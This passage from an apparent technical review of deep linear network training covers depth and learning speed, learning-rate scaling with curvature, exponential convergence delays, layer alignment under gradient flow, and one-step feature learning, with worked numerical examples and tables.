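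The starting weights were random, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and far from balanced relative to their size. With one hidden unit, the first layer's 128 weights have a squared length of about 0.013, while the square of the second layer's single weight is typically about 0.0001. The rule still worked, which fits the error bound of Watanabe and colleagues, because an imbalance of 0.013 matters little once the layers have grown. The test covered only one task with a single output, and it compared only losses, which can be the same for two different sets of weights.

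### Why no added penalty can reproduce the rule

A regulariser is a term added to the loss to influence training, such as a penalty on large weights. Although the depth rule depends only on W and the gradient at W, Arora and colleagues proved that no regulariser can make a shallow model follow the same path as a single-output network of depth 3 or more, as long as the gradient of the original loss is continuous near W = 0 and not zero there. The proof needs at least two inputs. With only one, a suitable modified loss always exists, because every continuous function of one variable is the derivative of another function.

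The proof uses a basic property of gradients. If a rule is the gradient of some function, we can picture that function as a landscape, where any walk that returns to its starting point climbs exactly as much as it descends. The proof considers a network of depth 3 and a loss whose gradient is the same vector e, of length 1, everywhere. The path runs in a straight line from −e through the origin to e, then returns along a semicircle of radius 1.

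On the straight part, the walk is parallel to W, so the rule multiplies the slope by 3‖W‖^(4/3), and the total climb is 18/7, or about 2.57. On the semicircle, the walk is perpendicular to W and ‖W‖ is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the descent is 2. The walk therefore arrives back where it started but 0.57 higher, which is impossible on any landscape. For other losses, the gradient is almost constant close to the origin, so a small enough loop leads to the same contradiction.

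At depth 2, the multiplier on the straight part is 2‖W‖ and the climb is exactly 2, so the contradiction disappears. For the linear loss W·u, which Arora and colleagues use as a counterexample, the two-layer rule is the gradient of ‖W‖(W·u). For the squared loss with whitened inputs, it is the gradient of ⅔‖W‖³ − ‖W‖(W·w*), where w* is the best W. If the inputs are instead correlated or have unequal variances, the two-layer rule is not the gradient of any function.

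Changing how we measure distance can reproduce the rule, although changing the loss cannot in general. Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss most for a given distance, so a different measure of distance produces a different direction. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) and Menon describe training from a balanced start as gradient flow on the original loss, with distances that depend on W. The distance assigned to a small change in W reflects how much the layers have to move to produce it. In the depth-2 example with W = (0.5, 0), lengthening W by a small amount δ requires a total squared change of δ² in the weights, because both layers can contribute. Moving W sideways by δ requires 2δ², because only the first layer can contribute.

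## Does depth make learning faster or slower?

Saxe et al. and Arora et al. disagreed on this question, and part of the disagreement is about what "faster" means. We can compare how fast the end-to-end weight c changes in two models when c is the same in both, or how long the models take to finish training, either at the same learning rate or with each at its own best learning rate. A deep model can be faster by the first measure and slower by the other two.

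### Speed at the same weight

With one input and N equal positive weights, depth multiplies the shallow model's rate, s − c, by N c^(2−2/N). The deep model therefore moves faster than a shallow one with the same c whenever this multiplier exceeds 1, which means

c > N^(−N/(2N−2))

The threshold falls from 0.50 for two layers to 0.44 for three and 0.40 for four, and approaches 1/√N for very deep models. As with two layers, a deeper model whose target s is below its threshold stays slower than the shallow model throughout training.

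A deep model usually spends most of its training time below the threshold. For example, under gradient flow with s = 1, a four-layer model that starts at c = 0.001 takes 15.4 units of time to reach c = 0.40 and only 0.8 more to reach 0.90. The shallow model takes 0.5 units to reach 0.40 and another 1.8 to reach 0.90.

### The slow escape from small weights

While c is tiny, the error stays close to s, and each of the N equal weights z follows dz/dt = s·z^(N−1). At depth 2 this is exponential growth, so weights of size ε need a time of about ln(1/ε)/s to become large. At greater depths, the time is about

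1 / ((N − 2) · s · ε^(N−2))

With s = 1, shrinking the starting weights ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the estimated learning time from 2.3 to 4.6 at depth 2, from 10 to 100 at depth 3, and from 50 to 5,000 at depth 4. Watanabe and colleagues proved the same dependence on ε for wide single-output networks with random starting weights.

Escaping the saddle at zero takes longer in deeper networks because the saddle is flatter. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, point out that with N layers the first N − 1 derivatives of the loss vanish there. They proved that the escape time grows without limit as random starting weights shrink towards zero. Their proof covers almost every start for up to three layers, but for deeper networks it only guarantees an escape with a probability of at least one half. They could not rule out that training gets stuck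 at a saddle, though they conjecture that it does not.

Whether the starting weights count as small depends on the network's width. In four-layer networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 units per hidden layer, Jacot and colleagues found that the first plateau got longer with width if the variance of the starting weights shrank faster than 1/width. If the variance was exactly 1/width, the plateau was equally long at widths of 100 and 1,000.

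These estimates keep the size of each weight fixed as layers are added, so the starting product gets much smaller with depth. A milder comparison keeps the starting product fixed. For a starting product of c = 0.001, each weight must be 0.03 in a two-layer model and 0.18 in a four-layer one. The table shows this comparison for s = 1. The times come from solving the depth-N equation, and the last column divides the learning rate by N, for reasons explained below.

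| Depth | Faster than shallow once c exceeds | Time to 90%, equal learning rates | Time to 90%, learning rate divided by N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 10.0 | 29.9 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 16.2 | 64.7 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 32.0 | 384 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 896 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0 | 1,008 |

At equal learning rates, learning time rises to about 32 as depth increases, then falls. Saxe and colleagues derived the limit in the last row, where an infinitely deep network learns in zero time. They also explained that no real network could do this, because training has to take steps of nonzero size, and in a very deep network steps of the usual size would overshoot.

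### Why tuning removes the gain

The largest usable learning rate depends on the curvature of the loss. In the shallow model the curvature is 1, so each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. A learning rate of 1 reaches the target in a single step, and a rate above 2 makes the error grow.

Now take a depth-N model that has reached its target with N equal weights, and move every weight by a small amount δ. The product changes by N s^(1−1/N) δ, so the loss rises by half the square of that, ½N² s^(2−2/N) δ². The squared distance moved is Nδ². Dividing twice the rise in the loss by this distance gives the curvature:

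N s^(2−2/N)

The curvature at the target is the same expression that multiplies the speed of learning when c = s. The largest stable learning rate is 2 divided by the curvature, so if depth makes the model learn ten times as fast near its target, the learning rate must be one tenth as large. This cancels the gain in speed, and learning still starts slowly. Saxe and colleagues calculated that between zero and the target, the curvature in the direction of travel is highest at the target, so the end of training limits the learning rate for the whole run.

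For s = 1 the curvature is N, so the last column of the table divides the learning rate by N. By this measure each added layer makes training longer, but the delay has a limit. Saxe and colleagues showed that an infinitely deep network takes longer than a two-layer one by an amount roughly proportional to s/c₀, where c₀ is the starting product. This delay is about 1,000 in the table, but it would be about 1 if training started at c₀ = 0.5.

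With several modes, a deep model can learn more slowly than a shallow one even near the solution and with tuned learning rates, because the strongest mode limits the learning rate for all of them. In the plant example, which has modes of strength 3 and 1, a balanced two-layer network has a maximum curvature of 6 at the solution. At a learning rate of 1/6, the error in the weaker mode shrinks by only a third per step. With whitened inputs, the shallow model can learn both modes in one step.

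### The best learning rate depends on the data

The curvature depends on both s and N, so no rule based on depth alone can give the right learning rate for every task. Going from 2 to 10 layers raises the curvature from 8 to 121 if s = 4, but only from 0.5 to 0.82 if s = 0.25. Suppose we take the best rate near the target for two layers and divide it by five for the ten-layer model. The new rate is large enough to make training unstable if s = 4, but about three times smaller than the best ten-layer rate if s = 0.25.

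Zhang, Latham and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Optimal Learning Rate Scaling Depends on Data in Deep Scalar Linear Networks*, using the one-input model, which has exact solutions at every depth. They found that rules that ignore the data fail to carry a good learning rate from one depth to another. They report that with the data-dependent rule, training no longer depends on the data and depends only weakly on depth, and the error shrinks at a constant rate even at infinite depth. They found similar effects in models with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output.

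*The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) reaches a related result with a linear network of width one. Dividing the network's output by a large constant γ means the weights have to grow to compensate, and the largest stable learning rate is proportional to γ^(2/N). The curvature formula gives the same result when γ replaces s and the loss is rescaled to match. The predicted scaling also appeared in experiments with ordinary neural networks, so the formula is useful beyond the linear model it was derived from.

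Other researchers have proposed rules for setting the learning rate that need no knowledge of the data. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) considers a linear residual network in which each of the N layers adds a small correction scaled by 1/√N. For the optimiser Adam, it concludes that the learning rate should shrink in proportion to 1/√N, since a larger one would make the hidden values explode as depth increases. In *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) developed a theory of why the best learning rate stays roughly constant as width and depth grow under one popular way of scaling up networks. Their result does not contradict that of Zhang and colleagues, because their networks are wide and start from random weights, while the layers in Zhang's networks are single numbers. The scalar result therefore does not show whether such rules work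 in wide networks.

All these rules give every layer the same learning rate. In *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers*, Pang, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026) calculated the test loss of two- and three-layer linear networks after one and two steps of gradient descent. Unequal rates could give the lowest loss on the first step, but equal rates were best on the second.

### Starting weights that shorten the delay

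The delay is proportional to 1/c₀, so starting with a larger product should shorten it. Saxe and colleagues tested both the limit on the delay and this remedy on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They trained linear networks with between 2 and 99 weight matrices and hidden layers of 1,000 units. At each depth, they tried twenty learning rates and kept the one that gave the fastest training.

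In one experiment, the layers started aligned, with every mode at a strength of 0.001. As predicted, the number of steps needed to reach a fixed training error levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/N. However, each step takes more computation in a deeper network.

Another experiment compared ways of choosing the starting weights. Training time grew with depth when the weights were drawn at random in the usual way, scaled so that each layer preserves the average length of its input. It did not depend on depth when the starting weights were random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every input exactly. Training each layer beforehand to reproduce its own input worked equally well.

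The usual method fails because its matrices preserve lengths only on average. Multiplying many of them makes a few directions very strong and most very weak, so most modes start close to zero. A product of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so it has a strength of 1 in every direction.

### When the delay grows exponentially

*Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) proves that when every layer is a single number, the number of steps gradient descent needs to converge can grow exponentially with depth. The proof covers two common kinds of starting weights, and training is slow for a different reason in each.

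The standard random start draws each weight from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average absolute value of such a weight is below 1 (about 0.8 for a normal distribution). For normal weights, the absolute value of a product of 50 weights averages about 0.00001. Every layer's gradient contains such a product, so the steps are tiny. Shamir showed that the gradient also stays tiny throughout a region around the start, so training cannot quickly reach a steeper region.

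The other start sets every weight close to 1, so that the product is neither tiny nor huge. Shamir's result applies here only when the target has the opposite sign, as when the product starts near 1 and has to reach −1. As all the weights fall below 1, their product quickly approaches zero and the gradient vanishes. Training is then very slow until one weight turns negative, after which the other weights can grow again and the model converges. Shamir also proved that, under some further conditions, a number of steps roughly exponential in depth is enough, so the estimate is close to the truth.

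To test whether matrices behave the same way, Shamir trained networks of 2 to 8 layers, each a 25 × 25 matrix, to represent the negative identity matrix. He ran each combination of depth and initialization type 50 times, for up to a billion steps per run. The results strongly suggested that the exponential growth can occur with matrices too. Shamir stresses that this does not make deep linear networks untrainable in general, and that wider layers, added noise or adaptive step sizes might avoid the problem.

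Shamir's result is compatible with the finite delay that Saxe and colleagues found because the two assume different starting weights. Saxe and colleagues hold the product of the starting weights fixed as depth increases and give it the right sign. In Shamir's random start, the product shrinks exponentially with depth, and in his other start, it has the wrong sign.

Square matrices have a similar sign problem. Gradient flow from a balanced start never changes the rank of W, so the determinant of an invertible W cannot reach zero and must keep its sign. In *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization Under Random Initialization*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025) proved that four-layer networks can learn from small random weights in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrices. Their theorem requires a target whose singular values are all equal and a penalty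 that keeps the layers balanced. With real-valued weights, the guarantee holds for only about half of all starts. They also showed that training by gradient flow from a balanced start fails at least half the time.

### What Arora and colleagues measured

Arora and colleagues returned to the ethanol task to test whether depth speeds up training once each model has a suitable learning rate. They trained models of depth 1, 2 and 3 from weights near zero, tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.5 for each, and kept the rate that trained fastest. The deeper models were slightly slower with the squared loss but much faster with the fourth-power loss.

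Arora and colleagues explain the difference with a task that has two weights and two training examples, each of which involves only one of the weights. Suppose the targets are 10 and 1 and both weights start near zero. With the fourth-power loss, each step of gradient descent on the shallow model shrinks an error Δ by a fraction ηΔ², where η is the learning rate. The first error starts near 10, so η has to stay below about 0.02 to prevent it from growing. At that rate, the second error shrinks by at most about 2% per step, and by only 0.02% once it has fallen to 0.1. With the squared loss, both errors shrink by the same fraction η, so the larger error doesn't limit how fast the smaller one can shrink.

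In a deeper model, the two weights share the factor ‖W‖^(2−2/N). This factor is small at first, which keeps the first weight from overshooting. When the first weight reaches 10, the factor at depth 2 is also about 10, so the second weight learns about ten times as fast as it would without the factor. The first weight remains stable because the fourth-power loss is almost flat where the error is small. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so the larger factor would make the first weight overshoot. Watanabe and colleagues give this as the reason the argument does not apply to the squared loss.

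For a two-layer model, Arora and colleagues estimated that the second weight's effective learning rate can be at least y/(4ε) times the shallow model's, where y is the first target and ε is the first weight's starting size. If y = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that factor is 2,500. But the estimate relies on a learning rate that brings the first weight almost exactly to its target in one step, so it doesn't show that such a large gain is typical.

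On the same ethanol task with the fourth-power loss, a three-layer model trained by plain gradient descent beat a single-layer model trained with AdaGrad or AdaDelta, two optimisers designed to speed up training by adapting the learning rate for each parameter. A single-layer model trained with Adam was considerably faster than the three-layer model trained by gradient descent. Adding layers to the model trained with Adam made it faster still, but that test used Adam's default learning rate instead of tuning it for each depth.

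Deeper models were slow to escape from near-zero weights. A four-layer model made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and an eight-layer model was still stuck after 100,000. None of the learning rates tried worked for the eight-layer model. This is unsurprising because the hidden layers had one unit each and the weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives the starting W a typical length of around 10⁻⁷ at depth 4 and 10⁻¹⁵ at depth 8.

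Arora and colleagues then added 1 to the diagonal entries of every weight matrix (near-identity initialisation). Both models began to learn immediately and trained faster than the single-layer model. With 128 inputs, W can turn towards its target without passing through zero, so Shamir's bad case does not apply here. The problem can occur with square matrices. Luo and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Bartlett and colleagues that training from the identity fails when the target is symmetric and has a negative eigenvalue.

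The last experiment used a small nonlinear network, a convolutional model for MNIST from a TensorFlow tutorial. Arora and colleagues replaced each of its two fully connected weight matrices with a product of two matrices, which added about 250,000 parameters to the original 1.6 million, or 15%. The training loss fell considerably faster. The gap was similar when they tuned the learning rate of each version separately, and changing the initial size of the weights in the new layers made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the gain did not depend on a particular choice of settings, but it comes from one network and one easy data set. Arora and colleagues expect that depth will speed up training in some nonlinear networks and slow it in others.

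### Hard tasks with the squared loss

In October 2026, Watanabe and colleagues identified a class of tasks where depth does help with the squared loss, at least under gradient flow. The tasks have one output and a great many inputs, whose variances decrease steadily from the first to the last. Low-variance inputs are slow to learn, so a task is hard if much of the target depends on them. A number p measures this difficulty, with smaller values for harder tasks. In a shallow model, the loss after training time t is proportional to t^(−p).

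For hard tasks, with p below 1, they proved that a network of depth N lowers the loss in proportion to t raised to the power

−pN / (1 + p(N − 1))

once it has escaped from its small starting weights. If p = 0.5, the exponent is −0.5 for one layer, −0.67 for two and −0.75 for three. Reducing the loss tenfold then takes 100 times as long in the shallow model, but only 32 times as long with two layers and 22 times with three. For easy tasks, with p above 1, the exponent is −p at every depth.

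The difference comes from the length of W. In a hard task, W keeps growing as the network learns more of the low-variance inputs, so the factor ‖W‖^(2−2/N) keeps growing too. In an easy task, W soon approaches its final length, and the factor stops increasing. Bordelon and Pehlevan had predicted that depth would not change the exponent. Watanabe and colleagues attribute that prediction to the use of a relation derived for two layers at every depth, but they note that the two analyses concern different settings.

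In simulations with standard random weights, the measured exponents approached the predicted ones as the number of inputs grew, but more slowly for deeper networks. The loss also fell faster in deeper networks on a task built from real images, for which p was about 0.48.

This gain probably would not survive tuning. The factor that speeds up learning also multiplies the curvature, so the largest stable step shrinks as W grows. Watanabe and colleagues show that the loss follows the same law at every depth if time is rescaled to run at a rate proportional to ‖W‖^(2−2/N). But if every step must be stable, this rescaled time can advance by at most a fixed amount per step. The deep model's loss would then fall no faster than t^(−p), where t counts steps, as in the shallow model.

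## How do layers that start out random come to share a direction?

The equations that describe each mode by a single number c assume that the layers are aligned, but layers with random weights are not. In a hidden layer of 100 units, two random directions are typically within about six degrees of a right angle, so one layer's strongest output direction is usually nearly perpendicular to the next layer's strongest input direction.

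Training has to align adjacent layers with each other and the whole network with the data. A conservation law that holds for any data explains the alignment between layers. Alignment with the data depends on the inputs and can take longer.

### What the conserved difference forces

For any two adjacent layers, gradient flow keeps the matrix

C_j = W_{j+1}ᵀ W_{j+1} − W_j W_jᵀ

at its starting value. The proof that balanced layers stay balanced already showed this, and it applies whether or not C_j starts at zero.

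The two parts of C_j describe the same hidden layer from either side. The eigenvectors of W_jW_jᵀ are the lower layer's output directions, and those of W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} are the upper layer's input directions. Each matrix's eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the corresponding layer's weights. If the starting weights have size ε, both parts and their difference start at about ε². Training can make the parts much larger, but their difference stays at about ε².

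Suppose the lower layer's strongest output direction is u, with singular value σ. Multiplying C_j by u on both sides shows that the upper layer stretches u by a factor whose square is within about ε² of σ². By the same argument in reverse, the upper layer's largest singular value is also close to σ. Once σ is much larger than ε, the upper layer therefore stretches u almost as much as it can stretch any direction. If it stretches no other direction nearly as much, u must nearly coincide with its strongest input direction. If two modes are equally strong, the law only requires the layers to share the plane that contains both.

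The earlier example, with one mode of strength s = 3 and two hidden units, shows this. The weights into the hidden units start at a = (0.1, 0) and the weights out of them at b = (0, 0.1), so the two vectors are at right angles. The conserved matrix has −0.01 and 0.01 on its diagonal. At the end of training, a is about (1.227, 1.223) and b is about (1.223, 1.227). The squares of their first entries still differ by 0.01, but the angle between the vectors is only 0.19 degrees.

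### Layers of rank one in classification

*Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) turns this argument into precise bounds for networks with one output. The last layer of such a network is a single row, so it has only one nonzero singular value. The layer below can differ from it only by the conserved matrix, so only one of that layer's singular values can grow large. The same reasoning applies to each layer down to the first.

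In each layer, the squares of all the singular values except the largest add up to at most a constant B, which depends only on the starting weights. Ji and Telgarsky also bound the angle θ between one layer's strongest output direction and the next layer's strongest input direction:

cos²θ ≥ 1 − (B + the squared starting sizes of the two layers) / σ²

A layer's size means its largest singular value, and σ is the upper layer's current size. If the numerator is 0.1, the angle is at most 18 degrees when σ = 1 and at most 1.8 degrees when σ = 10.

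Ji and Telgarsky's main theorem applies these bounds to classification with two classes that a linear model can separate perfectly. It requires a loss, such as the logistic loss, that keeps falling towards zero as the predictions become more confident but never reaches zero with finite weights. They proved that under gradient flow the loss approaches zero and every layer grows without limit. Each weight matrix, divided by its overall size, approaches a matrix of rank one, and the angles between adjacent layers approach zero.

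The theorem does not require small starting weights, because the weights grow without limit and any initial mismatch between layers eventually becomes negligible. With the squared loss, the weights stop growing at a finite size, so the layers align closely only if their weights start small.

The theorem requires a start where the gradient is not zero and the loss is no higher than that of a model that always outputs zero. With symmetric random weights, at most half of all starts meet the loss condition immediately. The logistic loss is convex in the end-to-end matrix W, so W and −W cannot both have a lower loss than the zero model, and the two are equally likely. For the other starts, the theorem applies once the loss falls to that level. Some never reach it, for example when two layers start as exact opposites, as in the earlier model with two weights.

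For the logistic loss, and under a further condition on the data, the network's overall direction approaches the one that separates the classes by the widest margin, as it does in a shallow model. Ji and Telgarsky extended their results to ordinary gradient descent with step sizes that shrink as the weights grow. The theorems describe only the limit of long training and give no rate, so they can't be used to predict how well aligned a network is when training normally stops.

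Ji and Telgarsky also trained AlexNet, a nonlinear image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In each of the last three layers, the largest singular value made up a much larger share of the matrix's overall size than the minimum possible. They describe this as a reduced form of the effect. They measured how close each layer was to rank one, but did not test whether adjacent layers shared a direction.

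### Alignment before the loss falls

The conservation law requires layers to be aligned once they have grown, but alignment can begin much earlier. In the example with two hidden units, the angle between a and b has fallen from 90 to 18 degrees by the time c reaches 1% of its target, when the loss has fallen by only 2%. By the time c reaches 10% of its target, the angle is 1.9 degrees.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this the silent alignment effect. Their analysis starts with a two-layer network that has one output, whitened inputs and small random weights. Here a is the first layer's response to the target's input direction, and b is the second layer's weights. While the network's output is close to zero, the error is close to s, so a + b grows as e^(st) and a − b shrinks as e^(−st), just as with two scalar weights. The first layer's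 response to every other input direction stays at its starting size. After a time equal to a few multiples of 1/s, the growing part dominates both layers, so they share a direction.

This alignment time does not depend on σ₀, the scale of the starting weights, but the loss falls later when σ₀ is smaller, at a time proportional to (1/s)ln(s/σ₀²). In our example, the angle reaches 18 degrees at t = 0.30 and c reaches half its target at t = 1.07. If the starting weights are ten times smaller, the angle still reaches 18 degrees at t = 0.30, when the loss has fallen by 0.02%, but c reaches half its target only at t = 1.83.

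Atanasov and colleagues track these changes with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the prediction for another. For a linear network with N layers and small starting weights, the kernel is N times as strong along the first layer's preferred input direction as in perpendicular directions. The single-output formula of Arora and colleagues gives the same ratio. Once the preferred direction has aligned with the target, the kernel grows only in overall scale. The trained network then makes the same predictions as kernel regression, a method with fixed features, using the network's final kernel.

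With three or more layers, the two stages are less distinct. In a three-layer network with starting weights of size σ₀, each layer changes at a rate of about sσ₀², so it turns noticeably after a time of about 1/(sσ₀). The weights take a time of the same order to grow well beyond their small starting values. Smaller starting weights therefore delay both stages by the same factor instead of separating them. In simulations of a three-layer network with 30 inputs and 50 hidden units per layer, alignment still came before the main fall in the loss.

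Several outputs make the requirement stricter, because the weakest mode has to align before the network learns the strongest. For two layers, Atanasov and colleagues require 1/s_min to be much smaller than (1/s_max)ln(s_max/u₀²), where u₀ is the starting size of a layer's weights. In the plant example, with modes of strength 3 and 1, the left side is 1, and the right side is 1.9 if u₀ = 0.1 and 3.4 if u₀ = 0.01. For the right side to be ten times the left, u₀ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

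Unwhitened inputs cause a different problem. The early gradient points along the correlation between inputs and target, which high-variance inputs dominate. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances 4 and 1, and the target is their sum. The best weights point along (1, 1), but the first layer initially turns towards (4, 1), which is 31 degrees away. It has to turn back while the loss is falling, so its direction does not settle before the loss falls. The two layers can still stay aligned with each other, because the conservation law does not depend on the data.

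Atanasov and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear networks. They trained a two-layer network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The kernel's alignment with the target settled at about t = 50, but the loss did not begin to move until about t = 300. In another experiment, with partly whitened photographs, the alignment kept changing as the loss fell. Since real data are rarely whitened, complete silent alignment is probably less common in practice than in these tests.

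### One step from random weights

Another way to study early alignment is to calculate exactly how a single gradient step changes random weights of ordinary size. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) did this in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* for a two-layer nonlinear network, changing only the first layer. They found that the gradient is almost exactly a rank-one matrix whose input direction is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its target. If the step size is above a threshold, the new weights have one singular value that stands out from the rest, and its input direction partly matches the linear part of the target. Below that threshold, the strongest direction in the new weights has no detectable relation to the target.

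Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, removed the nonlinear step, which let them analyze any number of layers. Their network has one output and very wide hidden layers, all of them trained along with the input and output layers. They scale the weights so that hidden values have an ordinary size but the initial predictions are almost zero. They scale the learning rate with the width so that one training step still changes the hidden values noticeably.

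They describe the change with the feature kernel, a table of similarities between inputs at a given layer. The entry for two inputs is the product of their hidden values, averaged over the units in that layer. Very wide random layers preserve the similarities between inputs, so before training every layer's table is close to the input kernel K, whose entries are x·x′/D for inputs with D numbers each.

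After one step with learning rate η on n examples, the table at hidden layer ℓ becomes

K + (η² d_ℓ / n²) K y yᵀ K,  where d_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6

and y is the list of targets. The added matrix has rank one because it is a column, Ky, multiplied by its own transpose. Each entry of Ky adds up the targets of all the training examples, weighted by their similarity to one input. If two inputs have entries of the same sign, the step makes them more similar, and if the signs differ it makes them less similar.

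The factor d_ℓ is 1, 5, 14 and 30 for layers 1 to 4. Suppose there are two training inputs with targets 1 and −1, and η = 1. K is the identity matrix, so each input has similarity 1 to itself and 0 to the other. The last column of the table gives the prediction for the first input from ridge regression (described below) with a penalty of 1.

| Hidden layer | d_ℓ | Similarity of each input to itself | Similarity between the inputs | Ridge prediction (target 1) |
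|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, before the step | – | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.25 | −1.25 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 14 | 4.50 | −3.50 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 30 | 8.50 | −7.50 | 0.94 |

The factor is a sum of squares, 1² + 2² + … + ℓ², which comes from how the change grows as it passes up through the layers. At each hidden layer, let g be the direction in which a change to the hidden values raises the network's output fastest. The step moves the first layer's output by one unit along its g. The second layer passes this on as one unit along its own g, and the change in its own weights adds another. Because the second layer is a random matrix, it also turns part of the incoming change into one unit at right angles to g, so the squared length of the total change is 2² + 1² = 5. At the third layer, the component along g grows to three units, the new sideways component is two units,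 and the old one is still one unit, so the squared length is 3² + 2² + 1² = 14.

The growth with ℓ thus comes from accumulated changes in all the layers below. The feedback between layers described earlier does not contribute, because a single step calculates every change from the starting weights alone.

Bhandarkar and Hanin checked the formula in networks with ten hidden layers and widths from 100 to 5,000, averaging over 50 random starts at each width. In the wide networks, the change in each layer's table closely matched the predicted rank-one matrix, and the strength of the change matched d_ℓ.

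### When the new features improve predictions

A feature kernel that reflects the target does not necessarily give better predictions on new data. To test whether it does, Bhandarkar and Hanin fixed the features from a given layer and fitted a new output layer to them by ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared size of the weights to the squared error on the training data. This penalty shrinks the predictions, making them less sensitive to noise. The shrinkage is strongest along directions in which the features vary little.

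They proved that the new features multiply the original ridge predictions by a number, c_λ, that is the same for every input and at least 1. In the two-input example, c_λ is 1.2 for layer 1 and 1.88 for layer 4. One gradient step therefore reverses some of the shrinkage without changing the direction of the fitted weights. With no penalty, c_λ is 1 and the step does not change the predictions.

The ridge penalty shrinks predictions by different amounts along different directions, but c_λ enlarges them all equally. With a small penalty and a strong update, the two together restore the predictions along high-variance directions and leave those along low-variance directions smaller than they would be without a penalty. This helps if the target depends mainly on the high-variance directions.

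In large problems, the size of the effect depends on the ratio η²d_ℓ/D. If this ratio is close to zero, so is the gain. With 1,000 inputs, the ratio reaches about 1 at the first hidden layer only if the step size η is about 32. Depth can make up for a smaller step, so η = 1 is enough at the fourteenth layer.

Enlarging the predictions can reduce one part of the prediction error while increasing another. The first part is bias, the error of the average prediction over many possible training sets. The second is variance, which comes from differences between training sets. Bhandarkar and Hanin showed that when the penalty is small, the learned features give lower bias but higher variance than the original features at the same penalty.

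To find out when this trade is worthwhile, they analysed data in which the inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + γ. The target is a linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance σ². The cosine of the angle between the target's direction and the high-variance direction is ρ. There are fewer examples than inputs, with a ratio ψ = n/D below 1. They proved that the best one-step predictor beats the best ridge predictor on the original features if

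(1 + γψ)² / [γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)²] < ρ²/σ² < (1 + γψ)³ / [γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)³]

The ratio ρ²/σ² acts as a signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose there are five times as many inputs as examples, so ψ = 0.2, and the noise has variance 1. With γ = 10, the condition holds if ρ is between 0.36 and 0.69. With γ = 1, ρ² would have to exceed 1.13, which is impossible because ρ is a cosine, so the theorem does not guarantee a gain even if the alignment is perfect. As γ becomes very large, the lower limit on ρ falls to 0.25.

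The proof relies on a small penalty improving the predictions of ridge regression on the original features, and above the upper limit the penalty no longer does so. The limit does not mean that too clear a signal makes the learned features worse. Bhandarkar and Hanin note that these features may also help outside the range.

The gain disappears if the inputs are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in every direction (γ = 0), or if the high-variance direction is at right angles to the target (ρ = 0). In both cases, no combination of step size, layer and penalty can improve on ordinary ridge regression on the original features with a penalty equal to the noise variance.

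Ba and colleagues did find gains with isotropic inputs. With a small step, the new features always gave a lower error than the original random ones, but never lower than the best linear model. With a step large enough to change the first layer's weights by about their own size, the network could beat the best linear model on some nonlinear targets. Bhandarkar and Hanin attribute the contrast to the nonlinear step. The comparisons also differ in their ridge penalties. Ba and colleagues proved their small-step result with the same penalty before and after the step, while Bhandarkar and Hanin used the best penalty for each set of features. A gain at a fixed penalty may only mean that the penalty was too strong for the original features.

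### What a single step leaves out

Bhandarkar and Hanin study a very wide linear network and data with at most one special direction. They replace the network's output layer with a ridge regression, so they measure how useful the features are, not how well the network itself would predict if training continued. They leave open whether the early changes predict the outcome of longer training.

After one step, the layers are also still far from fully aligned with each other. The change in each layer's weights has rank one, with an output direction g. For the change in the next layer's weights, the input direction is the sum of the hidden vectors for the training inputs, each multiplied by that input's target. The dot product of a hidden vector with g is proportional to the network's prediction for that input, and the initial predictions are almost zero, so the two directions start almost at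 right angles, like a and b in the example with two hidden units. The first step begins to turn the layers towards each other, but how quickly they align after that depends on later steps, which the one-step formula does not cover.

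## Why do a few strong features get learned first?

Suppose a target depends on two uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, whose signal strengths are 1 and 0.5. A feature here is a single input, or a fixed combination of inputs, that belongs to one mode. We train models of depth 1, 2 and 3 at the same learning rate. Both end-to-end weights start at 0 in the depth-1 model and at 0.001 in the other two. The third column of the table shows how much of the weak feature each model has learned when the strong one reaches half its target.

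| Depth | Time when the strong feature is half learned | Weak feature at that time | Time when the weak feature is half learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 3.45 | 6.0% | 6.21 |
| 3 | 9.14 | 1.2% | 17.84 |

At depth 1, each weight follows dc/dt = s − c. The weak feature's weight moves half as fast but has half as far to go, so both weights are at the same fraction of their final values throughout training.

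At depth 2, the strong feature behaves like the earlier example with s = 1, where the ratio c/(s − c) grows 999-fold by t = 3.45. The weak feature's ratio grows at half the exponential rate, so in the same time it grows only by a factor of √999, or 31.6. It rises from 1/499 to 0.063, which corresponds to c = 0.030, or 6% of the target.

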